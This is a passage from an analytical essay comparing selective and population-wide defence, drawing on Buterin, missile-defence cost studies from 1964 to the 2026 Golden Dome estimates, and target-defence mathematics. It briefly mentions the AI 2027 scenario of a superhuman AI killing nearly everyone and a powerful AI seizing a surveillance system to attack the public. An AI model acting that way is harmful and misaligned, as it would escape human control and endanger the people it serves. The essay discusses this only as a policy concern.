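The contrast with castles is a political argument against selective defence. Buterin argues that when attack is easy and defence is hard, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and then stay in charge permanently. People who can easily defend themselves have less need of a protector. He adds that central authorities are often a source of danger, and gives three examples from COVID-19: government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread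 through the air, and compulsory measures produced a political backlash. The first example is weak because the origin of the virus remains in dispute. The second is much stronger, and is relevant here because bad advice from one central body affected protection almost everywhere.

In July 2025 Buterin applied these ideas to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Finding every attacker would require surveillance of everybody, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo, replying on behalf of the *AI 2027* team in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), says that societies hunt murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

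Buterin's warning about capture is persuasive for only some central defences. Seizing a national surveillance system would give someone power over every citizen, but seizing a warehouse of respirators would not. Raieste and colleagues, who want a strong central core, share his worry about surveillance. They fear that an attacker could goad a democracy into spying on its own people, so they would leave unnecessary surveillance features out of defensive tools. They would also let citizens see which officials have looked at their data, as Estonians have been able to do since 2017. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to limit what defenders can do to the public, but a weaker reason to reject selective defence, because measures such as hardening a waterworks give nobody power over the public.

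### Defences that do not need to know the target

Buterin's best examples are passive measures that work wherever the attack happens, so nobody has to predict which city an attacker will choose. An air filter in a school removes an engineered virus just as it removes an ordinary one. Ventilation and lamps that kill germs with short-wave ultraviolet light work the same way.

Buterin roughly estimates how much such measures could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Better air quality might cut it by a factor of four, instant tests for infection by a further factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would reduce the number of people each patient infects by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles.

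The claim about measles is optimistic. Textbooks usually say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would only just be enough and a factor of 10 would not. But most diseases spread less easily than measles, which leaves much more room for error. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and the immune boost in particular depends on treatments that do not yet exist in a form that governments could give to everyone.

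Buterin also expects software to become safer for everyone. If only an attacker has an excellent AI bug-finder, the attacker will find many flaws in the short run. Once developers have equally good tools, they can search their code before releasing it, and every user gets the safer version. Buterin admits he is more hopeful about this than most cybersecurity experts.

### Two weeks of food and water

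Stored food and water are the cheapest form of population defence. The Nordic countries include civilians in "total defence", which Raieste and colleagues describe as one national plan covering conscripts, reservists and civil protection. Raieste and colleagues want to organise cyber defence in the same way, with professionals, reservists and citizens who can recognise a forged message.

In late 2024 Sweden sent every household a brochure called *In Case of Crisis or War*, which asks people to prepare to manage on their own for at least a week. It also tells them that if Sweden is attacked, any claim that it has surrendered is false. This warning is a defence against impersonation that costs almost nothing and reaches people before any forged video of a prime minister does. Sweden has also had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022 to identify and answer foreign manipulation. Taiwan relies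 on fast corrections, which its ministries sign and publish within about an hour of a rumour.

In October 2026, after the attack on the French supermarkets, Andreas Stuhlmüller advised people to prepare for two weeks of major disruption. Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, an AI research company, and thinks that AI-powered attacks could plausibly hit power, banking, internet or water supplies within a year. Tom's Guide lists his recommendations:

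- at least 14 gallons (53 litres) of water per person, and two weeks of food that keeps without a refrigerator
- enough cash for several weeks, and a hand-crank radio
- a satellite internet kit, at about $150 plus $10 a month
- a battery and a folding solar panel to run phones and laptops, at about $1,250, or a $5,000 set with a generator that might also run a refrigerator

Tom's Guide points out that Stuhlmüller gave no evidence that such attacks will come within the year. But the water and food would be just as useful after a storm, so the advice can be worth following even if his forecast is wrong.

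The full list would be expensive for a whole country. The United States has about 130 million households, and the $1,250 power kit alone would cost them over $160 billion. Water, food, a radio and some cash provide much of the benefit for far less. They also help selective defence to work, because the four-pillars plan relies on most people staying at home, which they can do only if they have food and water. But stored food does little for a patient who depends on a dialysis clinic, and people with little money or space are the least likely to store any.

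### Slow, costly and poorly followed

Sceptics of population defence say that it takes too long, costs too much and depends on people following instructions. Buterin found the objection about time the most compelling criticism of his programme. Some AI safety researchers expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence within another three, which would leave too little time to re-equip the world's buildings and computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that defences seldom arrive before the harm, even when the technology for them exists. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by AI.

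Buterin answers partly by proposing ways to gain time. One is to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a weekly approval, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This might work, but it relies on central control, which his programme distrusts. He also partly accepts the case for selective defence. He would like everyone to have a personal AI that spots manipulation, but he concedes that universal adoption would be very difficult in a short time, and that giving such tools to politicians, civil servants and key people in companies might be enough.

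Some measures protect people by default, unless somebody deliberately switches them off. They are a better answer to the complaint that people do not follow advice, because they do not need everyone's cooperation. Somebody still has to install and maintain them.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it work without public compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates for phones, browsers and cloud services | The supplier | Yes |
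| Updates for industrial controllers, medical devices and old government systems | Each owner | No, and these systems are slow to repair |
| Filtered air in schools, offices and shops | Building owners | Yes, for everyone inside |
| A one-day hold on a first payment to a new recipient | Banks | Mostly, though a determined victim can wait |
| Masks, tests and staying at home when ill | Everyone | No |
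| Stored food and water | Each household | No |
| Checking that a message is genuine | Everyone | No |

The case for automatic updates has become stronger as attackers have become faster. Raieste and colleagues cite figures showing that the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. An update that a device's owner has to approve may easily come too late. A hold on payments would help against modern fraud for a similar reason. PYMNTS reports that nearly two-thirds of scam victims pay within 24 hours of first contact, so even a short delay would give many of them, or their banks, time to notice the scam.

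Defaults achieve less in Buterin's pandemic calculation. Of his three factors, only the fourfold gain from better air works entirely by default. The threefold gain from testing requires infected people to stay at home, and the immune boost requires people to take a treatment. Better air alone would stop a disease if each patient would otherwise infect fewer than four others. That would probably have been enough for the original strain of COVID-19, but far from enough for measles. Buterin seems to recognise this. In a story set in 2042, he imagines filtered air providing most of the protection against a new virus, while 60 percent of people put on masks when a sensor detects it and stay at home if they test positive.

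Automatic updates also bring back the danger of capture, because they give one supplier a way into every customer's machines. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a company's routine software updates. The breach affected roughly 18,000 customers and nine American federal agencies. Publishing the code does not remove the risk, since in 2024 somebody planted a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source tool. Filtered air is therefore the better example of Buterin's principle. If the filters in a country's classrooms were not connected to the internet, an attacker would have to disable them school by school.

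## The cost of wider coverage in missile defence, from Nike-X to Golden Dome

Air filters and automatic updates can protect more people at a modest extra cost. Missile defence is a much harder case for supporters of population defence, and it is unusually well documented. Since the late 1950s, American officials have estimated the cost of defending cities, missile silos and the whole country, and many of their calculations are now public. They make it possible to test whether a government can afford wider coverage.

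### One battery for every city

The US Army's first design, Nike-Zeus, would have placed nuclear-tipped interceptors near cities. In 1962 test interceptors passed close enough to dummy warheads over the Pacific to have destroyed them. But the radars turned mechanically and could follow very few objects at once, so several warheads arriving together, or one warhead among cheap decoys, would have overwhelmed the system. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy it.

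Nike-X, which replaced Nike Zeus in 1963, had electronically steered radars that could track many objects and a fast short-range missile called Sprint. Sprint waited until incoming objects reached the atmosphere, where air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads. This narrowed the coverage, because an interceptor fired in the last seconds can protect only what is close to it. Pentagon analysts estimated that each Nike-X unit could protect a circle 10 nautical miles (about 19 km) in radius. They put the cost of each unit's central radar and buildings at $400 million and each interceptor at $1.25 million, so each additional city would cost $400 million before interceptors.

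### The price of each further survivor

These figures come from *Damage Limiting* (1964), a declassified study for the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering. It models a Soviet attack in 1970 on a US population of 210 million, with a five-megaton warhead on each Soviet missile and a further 5,000 megatons falling on military targets. It then estimates how many Americans would survive at different levels of spending, assuming that the Pentagon always bought the most effective mix.

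| Total spending | What it buys | Survivors of 400 missiles on cities | Extra cost per extra survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing new | 30% | – |
| $70 million | 70 million places in fallout shelters | 38% | about $4 |
| $5.8 billion | 230 million places in better fallout shelters | 52% | about $200 |
| $15.1 billion | The same shelters, plus missile and bomber defences for 15 areas | 58% | about $740 |
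| $23.2 billion | The same, for 30 areas | 62% | about $960 |
| $35.9 billion | The same, for 60 areas | 66% | about $1,500 |

The last column is the added money divided by the added survivors. It is approximate because the analysts rounded their percentages, but each step clearly costs more per added survivor than the one before. Interceptors go to the most valuable cities first, so each later battery protects fewer people but needs the same radar.

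On the table's figures, defending 60 areas would have been worth the price if the attack had stayed at 400 missiles. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1964, so the most expensive lives to save would have cost about $15,000 each in today's money. If the chance of such an attack had been only one in a hundred, that would be about $1.5 million per expected life saved. American agencies now routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life.

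### What the attacker can do about it

The attack would probably have grown beyond 400 missiles, so the analysts also worked out the cost-exchange ratio by calculating what the United States would have to spend to offset one more Soviet missile. They put the price of a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million.

| Industry surviving | Population surviving, with full fallout shelters | Cost to offset one more missile | Multiple of the missile's price |
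|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | $80 million | 3 |
| 60% | 69% | $140 million | 6 |
| 70% | 75% | $260 million | 10 |
| 80% | 82% | $500 million | 20 |

The cost-exchange ratio for missile defence depends on how much of the population the government wants to survive. It would have to outspend the attacker three to one for 62 percent of its people to survive, and twenty to one for 82 percent. A richer country can afford to spend somewhat more than its attacker, but hardly twenty times as much.

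The analysts found that the United States could save Americans more cheaply by spending some of the money on missiles that would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. With the best mix, each extra dollar of Soviet spending cost the United States about 90 cents to offset, even with 70 percent of industry surviving. But this depended on the Soviet Union keeping three missiles at each launch site, so that one American warhead could destroy all three. If Soviet planners put each missile in a separate place, the cost rose to $3. Missiles on submarines were worse still, because the United States could not target them. The Soviet Union later built single silos and a large submarine fleet, so the favourable ratio would not have lasted.

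Another disadvantage of the cheaper mix was that it required the United States to hit Soviet missiles on the ground, so the most economical way to protect American cities looked much like preparing to strike first.

The analysts assumed that Soviet planners would know which cities had interceptors and would attack those cities only after destroying many undefended places. If the planners had instead insisted on hitting the biggest cities first, the $15.1 billion programme could have saved up to 14 percent more of the population. A partial defence therefore largely moves an attack elsewhere. This weakens the case for defending only selected cities, but the cost per survivor rises as coverage widens.

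The analysts also concluded that defending against only missiles or only bombers would be useless in a mixed attack, because the other weapon would destroy the same cities. In January they expected bomber defence to add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of missile defence. In September, *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), a follow-up that drew on new work by each of the armed services, raised that estimate to about 20 percent.

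The follow-up confirmed that fallout shelters were the best first purchase. It also ranked interceptors above blast shelters, partly because nobody knew whether 90 percent of people would reach a blast shelter in time or be able to come out afterwards. The interceptors' performance was uncertain too. The January analysis gave each one an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, although no Nike-X interceptor had yet flown against a warhead.

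### The thin shield and its neighbours

On 18 September 1967 McNamara spent most of a speech in San Francisco arguing against missile defence. He repeated his warning that the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel a heavy shield, so both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer. He said money was not the obstacle, because a shield that could keep everything out would be worth many times the $40 billion then being discussed. Near the end he announced that the United States would build a light system against China for about $5 billion.

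This system, Sentinel, widened coverage by a different method. Its main interceptor, Spartan, would destroy warheads above the atmosphere with a large nuclear explosion. One Spartan site could cover an area hundreds of kilometres across, so fewer than twenty sites could give some protection to the whole country. The defence was weaker, however, because light decoys travel as fast as warheads above the atmosphere, and Spartan had to intercept before air resistance could separate them. Sentinel therefore made sense only against an enemy with few missiles and poor decoys, which American planners expected China to be for some years.

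Political opposition to Sentinel began in the cities it was meant to protect. The Army chose sites near cities including Boston, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. Spartan's range allowed the sites to be farther away, but nearby sites would have made it easier to add Sprint missiles to defend the cities later. When residents learned that the government planned to keep nuclear warheads in their suburbs, some feared an accident and others feared that the batteries would attract Soviet missiles. Scientists from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, helped organise opposition there. In January 1969, more than a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, and the following week the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, stopped work on the sites.

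The protesters had some reason to object. A battery would protect the whole region but put the risks on a few suburbs, and the threat from China was still hypothetical. Protecting everyone requires placing defences near almost everyone, and the neighbours may refuse them. Cost estimates for population defence usually leave out this resistance.

### Nixon moves the interceptors to the silos

On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. He said he wanted to protect the American people completely but could not. Even the heaviest city defence his officials had considered would have left a catastrophic number of dead after an all-out Soviet attack, and it might have looked to the Soviet Union like preparation for an American first strike.

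Nixon intended Safeguard to protect the missiles the United States needed for retaliation, defend the public against the small attack China might manage within a decade, and guard against an accidental launch from anywhere. Safeguard used the same Spartan and Sprint missiles as Sentinel, but its first sites would be at missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. The Senate came within one vote of stopping it in August 1969, when Vice President Agnew broke a tie.

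The move gave the interceptors an easier task, because a missile field, unlike a city, can take heavy losses and still serve its purpose. An attacker has to destroy nearly all the silos to avoid retaliation, so each missile the defender saves is a serious setback for the attacker. Few people live near the fields, so there was also less opposition.

### Why a shield for cities can look like a threat

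Nixon's second reason, that a city defence might look like part of a first strike, is the core of the stability argument. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield hardly matters against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop all 100 that remain for retaliation.

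Leaders of the country without a shield can make the same calculation. They would want more missiles, so that enough would get through. In a crisis they might also be tempted to launch early, before most of their missiles were destroyed. In testimony for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, the witness made both points about current American homeland defences, arguing that they raise the odds of nuclear escalation in a crisis and the cost of competition in peacetime.

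Defending silos has neither effect. It preserves a country's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed, so the country must still fear the other side's retaliation. Many people who opposed Sentinel on principle could therefore accept defending missile fields, although they often doubted that Safeguard would work.

The argument depends on the first strike succeeding. If 300 of the 1,000 missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, at least 300 will survive, and a shield that stops 100 does not save the attacker's cities. Russia, with its large and varied forces, therefore has less reason to fear a limited American shield than a country with a small arsenal that an attacker might mostly destroy.

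### The treaty of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in May 1972. The treaty banned each side from defending its whole country or laying the foundations for such a defence. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The treaty also restricted large radars, which take years to build and would have been the first sign of a wider system.

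Two years later the countries agreed to keep one site each, and both chose the one they had already begun. The Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow, and the United States kept the one defending the silo field at Grand Forks in North Dakota. Congress had refused to pay for a site around Washington. American politicians would have found it hard to justify to voters a system that defended only the city where they themselves worked, a problem Soviet leaders did not face. The Moscow system defended the Soviet leadership and also protected the several million people who lived nearby.

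The American site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day. By then Soviet missiles were starting to carry several warheads each, and 100 interceptors could not have coped with many such missiles. Safeguard, which had cost about $6 billion, counts against the idea that selective defence escapes the cost-exchange problem. Silos were much easier to defend than cities, but 100 interceptors were still too few, and the treaty prevented the Army from adding more.

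### The reply from supporters of defence

Donald Brennan's objections to living as hostages had unexpected support from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. When Johnson and McNamara urged him in June 1967 to give up missile defence, Kosygin answered that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons should be limited instead. The Soviet government had accepted limits on defence by 1972, but it never gave up the system around Moscow.

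Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, gave a recent version of the reply in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Senator Angus King had asked why deterrence would not work against China when it had worked for decades against the Soviet Union. Berkowitz answered that "strategic stability cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability". He said Russia and China have long built their own air and missile defences, and object to American ones because these make it harder to threaten the United States.

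Berkowitz is right to be somewhat suspicious of countries that call vulnerability stabilising while building defences of their own. But the defence around Moscow covers only one region, and neither Russia nor China could stop a large American missile attack, so in practice both have accepted that most of their people are vulnerable. Even if they are insincere about stability, they might still build more missiles in response to an American shield.

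There is historical evidence for both sides. The United States began putting several warheads on each missile partly to overcome Soviet defences, which fits the stability argument. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme of decoys and hardened warheads, so that a few British submarines could still threaten Moscow. But both superpowers went on enlarging their arsenals for more than a decade after the treaty restricted defences, although the restriction may have removed one cause of the growth.

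Chevaline also shows that cost-exchange ratios vary with the attacker. The Moscow system could not have saved the city from the United States, but it imposed a heavy cost on Britain, which had few missiles and could not easily buy hundreds more. A thin defence makes most sense against such an attacker.

### Narrower missions for smaller budgets

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which revived the hope of protecting everyone. Two years later Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, proposed that the United States deploy such defences only if they could survive an attack and were "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defence had to be cheaper than adding offence. This made the cost-exchange ratio a formal test, which the programme never passed.

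Congress meanwhile looked for cheaper missions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, priced the administration's plan and three alternatives in *Strategic Defenses* (1989), reasoning that a smaller budget might require a different mission. In 2000 it priced a thin shield, built in stages, against a small attack on any part of the country. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense*, the second stage would have brought the total to nearly $36 billion and the third, most capable stage to nearly $49 billion. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a similar system, with most of its interceptors in Alaska. Berkowitz described it to the senators as a single layer meant for a small attack from North Korea.

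### Golden Dome and the return of a shield for everyone

President Trump's order of 27 January 2025 called for a much more ambitious design that would defend the country against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which means China and Russia as well as North Korea. Trump later named the project Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion and take three years.

The Pentagon did not publish a design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) devised one that would do broadly what the order called for. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including just over $1 trillion to acquire it. The design has four layers of interceptors, one in orbit and three on the surface, plus tracking satellites and a command network.

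More than 60 percent of the money would go on 7,800 satellites that carry interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the report at length, explains why the number is so high:

1. The satellites are meant to destroy missiles during the three to five minutes when their engines are burning.
2. To reach a missile in that time, a satellite has to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up.
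3. A satellite at that height cannot stay above one place. It circles the Earth, and most of the time it is too far from the launch site to help.
4. Engaging ten missiles with two shots each requires 20 satellites within reach at every moment. Keeping 20 within reach takes 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one that can fire.
5. Thin air at that height drags the satellites down after about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would therefore take about 30,000 of them, at an average of $22 million each.

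Engineers express the fourth step as an "absentee ratio". The ratio depends on the speed of the interceptor and on the missile it has to catch, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a study of such constellations by the think tank FPRI. A faster interceptor can reach further, so the constellation would need fewer satellites.

Unlike batteries that guard particular cities, the space layer intercepts missiles near their launch site, so covering the whole country costs no more than covering one city. But the layer becomes extremely expensive as the attack grows. Defending against a wave of ten missiles would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion per missile. If stopping an eleventh missile launched from the same region required another 780 satellites, the cost-exchange ratio would be above 100 to one even for an attacker who paid $500 million per missile, compared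 with 20 to one for the worst figure in 1964.

Ten missiles is also a small attack. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego estimate in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles, and that one Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads without authority from Moscow. The surface layers would have to deal with whatever the satellites missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the upper surface layer would have three sites with 60 interceptors each. The budget office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have. Lamb and Grego point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without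 demonstrating that it can stop even one long-range missile under realistic conditions.

Leaving out the space layer would cut the cost to $448 billion. But Defense One (2026) quotes the budget office as warning that the system would then fall short of the president's order, in which he specifically asked for interceptors in space.

### What $185 billion would cover

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035, less than a sixth of the budget office's figure. Part of the difference is that his estimate covers a shorter period. The budget office suggested that the Pentagon may also be planning a more limited system or expecting other parts of the defence budget to pay for some of it.

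The first reason seems important. The initial 7,800 satellites, at $22 million each, would cost about $172 billion. That would leave $13 billion of the $185 billion for every radar, surface interceptor, tracking satellite and computer. The full $185 billion cannot buy the shield that the budget office priced unless interceptors in space become far cheaper or a great deal of the money comes from other budgets.

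Guetlein disputes the comparison. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, the general says the budget office priced technology from the early 2000s, meant "for a different fight" in which each battery guards a small area. At the Senate hearing, King noted that defending Guam will cost about $3.5 billion, so the Golden Dome budget would pay for about 50 such places. Guetlein replied that protecting a single jewel in a museum takes an enormous number of guards and alarms, while protecting the whole museum only requires securing the perimeter.

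The analogy is reasonable for sensors and command networks, which can serve many batteries at once, but less convincing for interceptors. A museum's guards stay at its few doors. The nearest equivalent against long-range missiles is a layer of interceptors in space, where only one in every 390 is in position when an attack comes. That layer is the largest item in the budget office's estimate, and it is not a small-area defence. Guetlein may have a much cheaper design, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check, because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

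In April Guetlein promised senators "a defense that protects every American", including people in Alaska and Hawaii. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the general announced a first stage, due by 2028, which will connect existing systems to defend against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Defences that depend on new technology would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing system in Alaska with extra batteries, some of them for the Washington area and for Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Such a system would give the whole population a thin defence, with somewhat more protection for leaders and commanders. This description of the 2028 version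 is a trade publication's guess, but it fits the announcement.

The second stage is far from certain. Guetlein has said that interceptors in space will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports that Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, and argues that they should cut the rest. In early December 2026, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition to develop the interceptors. It added that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt the country needs the project.

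Golden Dome has so far followed the same course as its predecessors. Nike-X was planned to defend cities, but by the end of Safeguard only one missile field was covered. Golden Dome began as a plan to protect everyone, and the part scheduled for the near future starts with protecting leaders and defending against small attacks.

### Which lessons apply beyond missiles

Other kinds of defence also cost more for each additional person they save. In the 1964 figures, fallout shelters for everyone provided 22 of the 36 percentage points of extra survival for about a sixth of the money. Masks and software updates are probably similar, in that a cheap measure for everyone provides much of the benefit and each later improvement costs more. If so, a government can pay for the cheap measure before it has to choose between protecting a few people and protecting everyone. Other defences can also divert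 attacks, since a hacker can skip a well-protected bank and attack a weaker target instead, just as a Soviet planner could skip a defended city.

The cost-exchange ratio applies much less widely. Missile defence is expensive largely because every incoming warhead uses up at least one interceptor, so the attacker can always force the defender to buy more. A software fix is not used up when it blocks an attack. Once a hospital has installed it, a thousand attempts to exploit the same flaw cost the hospital little more than one. Respirators wear out, but no faster when an attacker releases more of a germ. Defence against drones, however, has almost exactly the same problem as missile defence. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports Guetlein as saying that firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at much cheaper weapons cannot work in the long run. AI that lets small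 crews launch more drones would make the problem worse.

The stability argument is narrower still, because it applies only where one country's safety depends on being able to hurt another country's people. Patching a hospital's computers or filtering the air in a school doesn't weaken anyone's deterrent. There are possible exceptions, such as a government that secretly vaccinated its whole population against a germ it meant to release. But criminal gangs and terrorist groups have no deterrent that a defence could weaken, so fear of provoking an arms race is not a good reason to leave people exposed to their attacks.

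Missile defence also has to meet a stricter standard than most other defences, because a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city. By contrast, a measure against a contagious disease can end an outbreak without preventing every infection.

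## The mathematics of choosing what to defend

Once a government has bought interceptors, it has to decide where to put them. R. C. Prim and W. T. Read worked out a rule for this in the late 1950s and early 1960s, at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Pentagon. *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* (Burr, Falk and Karr, 1983) reports that the Pentagon's 1964 *Damage Limiting* study used the rule to place its interceptors. The rule applies to any defence that attacks deplete, which today includes anti-drone missiles and the working hours of security specialists.

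### A ceiling on the gain from each weapon

The planner starts by choosing a ceiling, L, on the value an attacker can destroy with each weapon. Washburn (2000), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, describes the aim as preventing "cheap kills". Suppose every interceptor stops one weapon, and any weapon that gets through destroys its target. A target worth v with k interceptors then takes k + 1 weapons to destroy, so the attacker gains v/(k + 1) per weapon. To keep that gain at or below L, the target needs v/L − 1 interceptors, rounded up to a whole number. A target worth L or less needs none, because destroying it gains the attacker at most L.

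Imagine a country with a capital worth 10, four power plants worth 5 each and 100 towns worth 1 each, for a total of 130. An attacker has 30 weapons. If the country has no defence, the attacker destroys the capital, the plants and 25 towns, worth 55 in total.

With a ceiling of 1, the capital gets nine interceptors, each plant gets four and the towns get none. These 25 interceptors cut the loss to 30. With a ceiling of 0.5, the capital gets 19, each plant gets nine and each town gets one. That takes 155 interceptors and cuts the loss to 15.

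| Defence | Interceptors | Loss to 30 weapons | Loss to 130 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55 | 130 |
| Selective (L = 1) | 25 | 30 | 130 |
| Broad (L = 0.5) | 155 | 15 | 65 |

Against 30 weapons, the selective defence is much more efficient. Each of its interceptors saves 1 unit, while the broad defence's 130 extra interceptors save only 15 units in total. But an attacker with 130 weapons can fire 10 at the capital, 20 at the plants and 100 at the towns. The selective defence then saves nothing, while the broad one still saves half the country. The broad defence becomes useless only when the attacker has 260 weapons.

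AI could raise the number of attacks on a country from 30 to 130 without making any single attack more powerful. If attacks become cheap enough for that to happen, a defence designed for a few expensive ones can stop working altogether, and only wider coverage helps.

But wider coverage also becomes very expensive. To hold the loss to D against K weapons, the planner must cap the loss per weapon at D/K. When every target has some defence, each extra weapon then requires V/D more interceptors, where V is the value of the whole country. Saving half the country takes two interceptors per extra weapon, and saving nine-tenths takes ten. The Pentagon's 1964 cost-exchange ratios rose in much the same way when planners tried to save more. Cheap attacks therefore weaken the case for selective defence without making population defence affordable, at least where each attack uses up an interceptor.

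### Who gains when the capital has interceptors

The selective defence can leave the towns worse off than no defence. Without interceptors, the attacker attacks the capital and the plants first and has enough weapons left to destroy 25 towns. With a ceiling of 1, the attacker gains the same amount per weapon from every target, so it can just as well ignore the capital and the plants and destroy 30 towns. The country as a whole still loses less than it would without interceptors.

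Karr's target defense principle, from *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (1981), is that defended targets should remain more attractive than undefended ones until the attacker has destroyed them. Otherwise the attacker avoids the defended targets, and the defender's interceptors are wasted.

The planner in the example could follow this principle by removing one interceptor from the capital and one from each plant. The attacker would then do best by using 25 weapons on those five targets and the last five on towns. The total loss would be 35 instead of 30, but 95 towns would survive instead of 70. Under Karr's principle, the interceptors around the capital protect the towns because the capital takes many weapons to destroy but is still worth attacking. People in the towns, though perhaps not those in the capital, might find this a better reason to defend the capital than any claim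 about its importance.

Because real interceptors sometimes miss, the rule gives the largest targets an even greater share of the defence. Burr and colleagues applied it to 72 American cities, using the 1980 census, interceptors that worked half the time and a ceiling of 200,000 people per weapon. New York got 139 of the 414 interceptors, about a third, although it had only about a sixth of the people in those cities. It needed so many because it had to survive a long series of warheads, and each of the early ones required several interceptors. If interceptors never missed, it would have needed 35. Thirty-nine cities with between 200,000 and 400,000 people got one interceptor each, and smaller cities got none.

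### Hiding a defence among many like targets

Prim and Read's rule assumes that the attacker knows where the interceptors are. Washburn thinks the rule is probably a mistake if the attacker cannot find out. The defender may then do better with what analysts call preferential defence, which means abandoning half of a group of identical targets and defending the rest strongly.

Suppose there are 12 identical missile silos, 12 interceptors and 24 attacking weapons. If each silo openly gets one interceptor, the attacker sends two weapons to each silo and destroys them all. The defender could instead assign the interceptors secretly and at random:

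- six silos get none
- two silos get one each
- two silos get two each
- two silos get three each

If the attacker again sends two weapons to each silo, the attack destroys the six undefended silos and the two with one interceptor, but the other four survive. No other division of the 24 weapons destroys more silos on average, because the first weapon sent to a silo has a one in two chance of destroying it and each of the next three adds only a one in six chance. The four silos survive only if the assignments stay secret, since an attacker who learned them could destroy all 12 silos with exactly 24 weapons.

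The advantage is just as large with more targets. Matheson (1966), in *Preferential Strategies*, considered 480 targets, 600 interceptors and 600 weapons. The best secret defence leaves 140 targets undefended and gives one interceptor each to 140, two each to 140 and three each to 60. The attacker can then expect to destroy 175 targets. If the defender spread the interceptors as evenly as possible and the attacker could see where they were, the attacker could destroy 300.

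The defender also has to guess the size of the attack. Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, tested what happens when that guess is wrong. In one case, the defender has 3,000 interceptors for 1,000 silos, expects at most 3,000 weapons, and gives no silo more than six interceptors. An attacker who knows this and has 7,000 weapons can destroy every silo by sending seven weapons to each. A defence planned for 7,000 weapons would have saved about 23 percent of the silos.

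Overestimating the attack also increases losses. A defence planned for 6,000 weapons leaves half the silos undefended, so an attacker with only 1,000 can destroy 500 of them. A defence planned for 1,000 weapons would have limited the loss to about 143. Cheap weapons make the size of an attack harder to predict, because an attacker can add thousands more after the defender has made a plan.

Preferential defence suits missile fields, such as the one Safeguard defended, because the country can retaliate from whichever silos survive. One battery can also cover many silos, so its location does not reveal which ones it will defend. Cities are too far apart for one battery to cover many of them, and they differ greatly in size. A government would also have to abandon many cities at random and hide this from their residents. It is hard to see how a democracy could do that, or why its citizens should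 accept it.

The method would work better for things that can replace one another. A bank with 12 copies of its records needs only one to survive, so it could secretly give a few copies much stronger protection than the rest.

### Attackers who look before they choose

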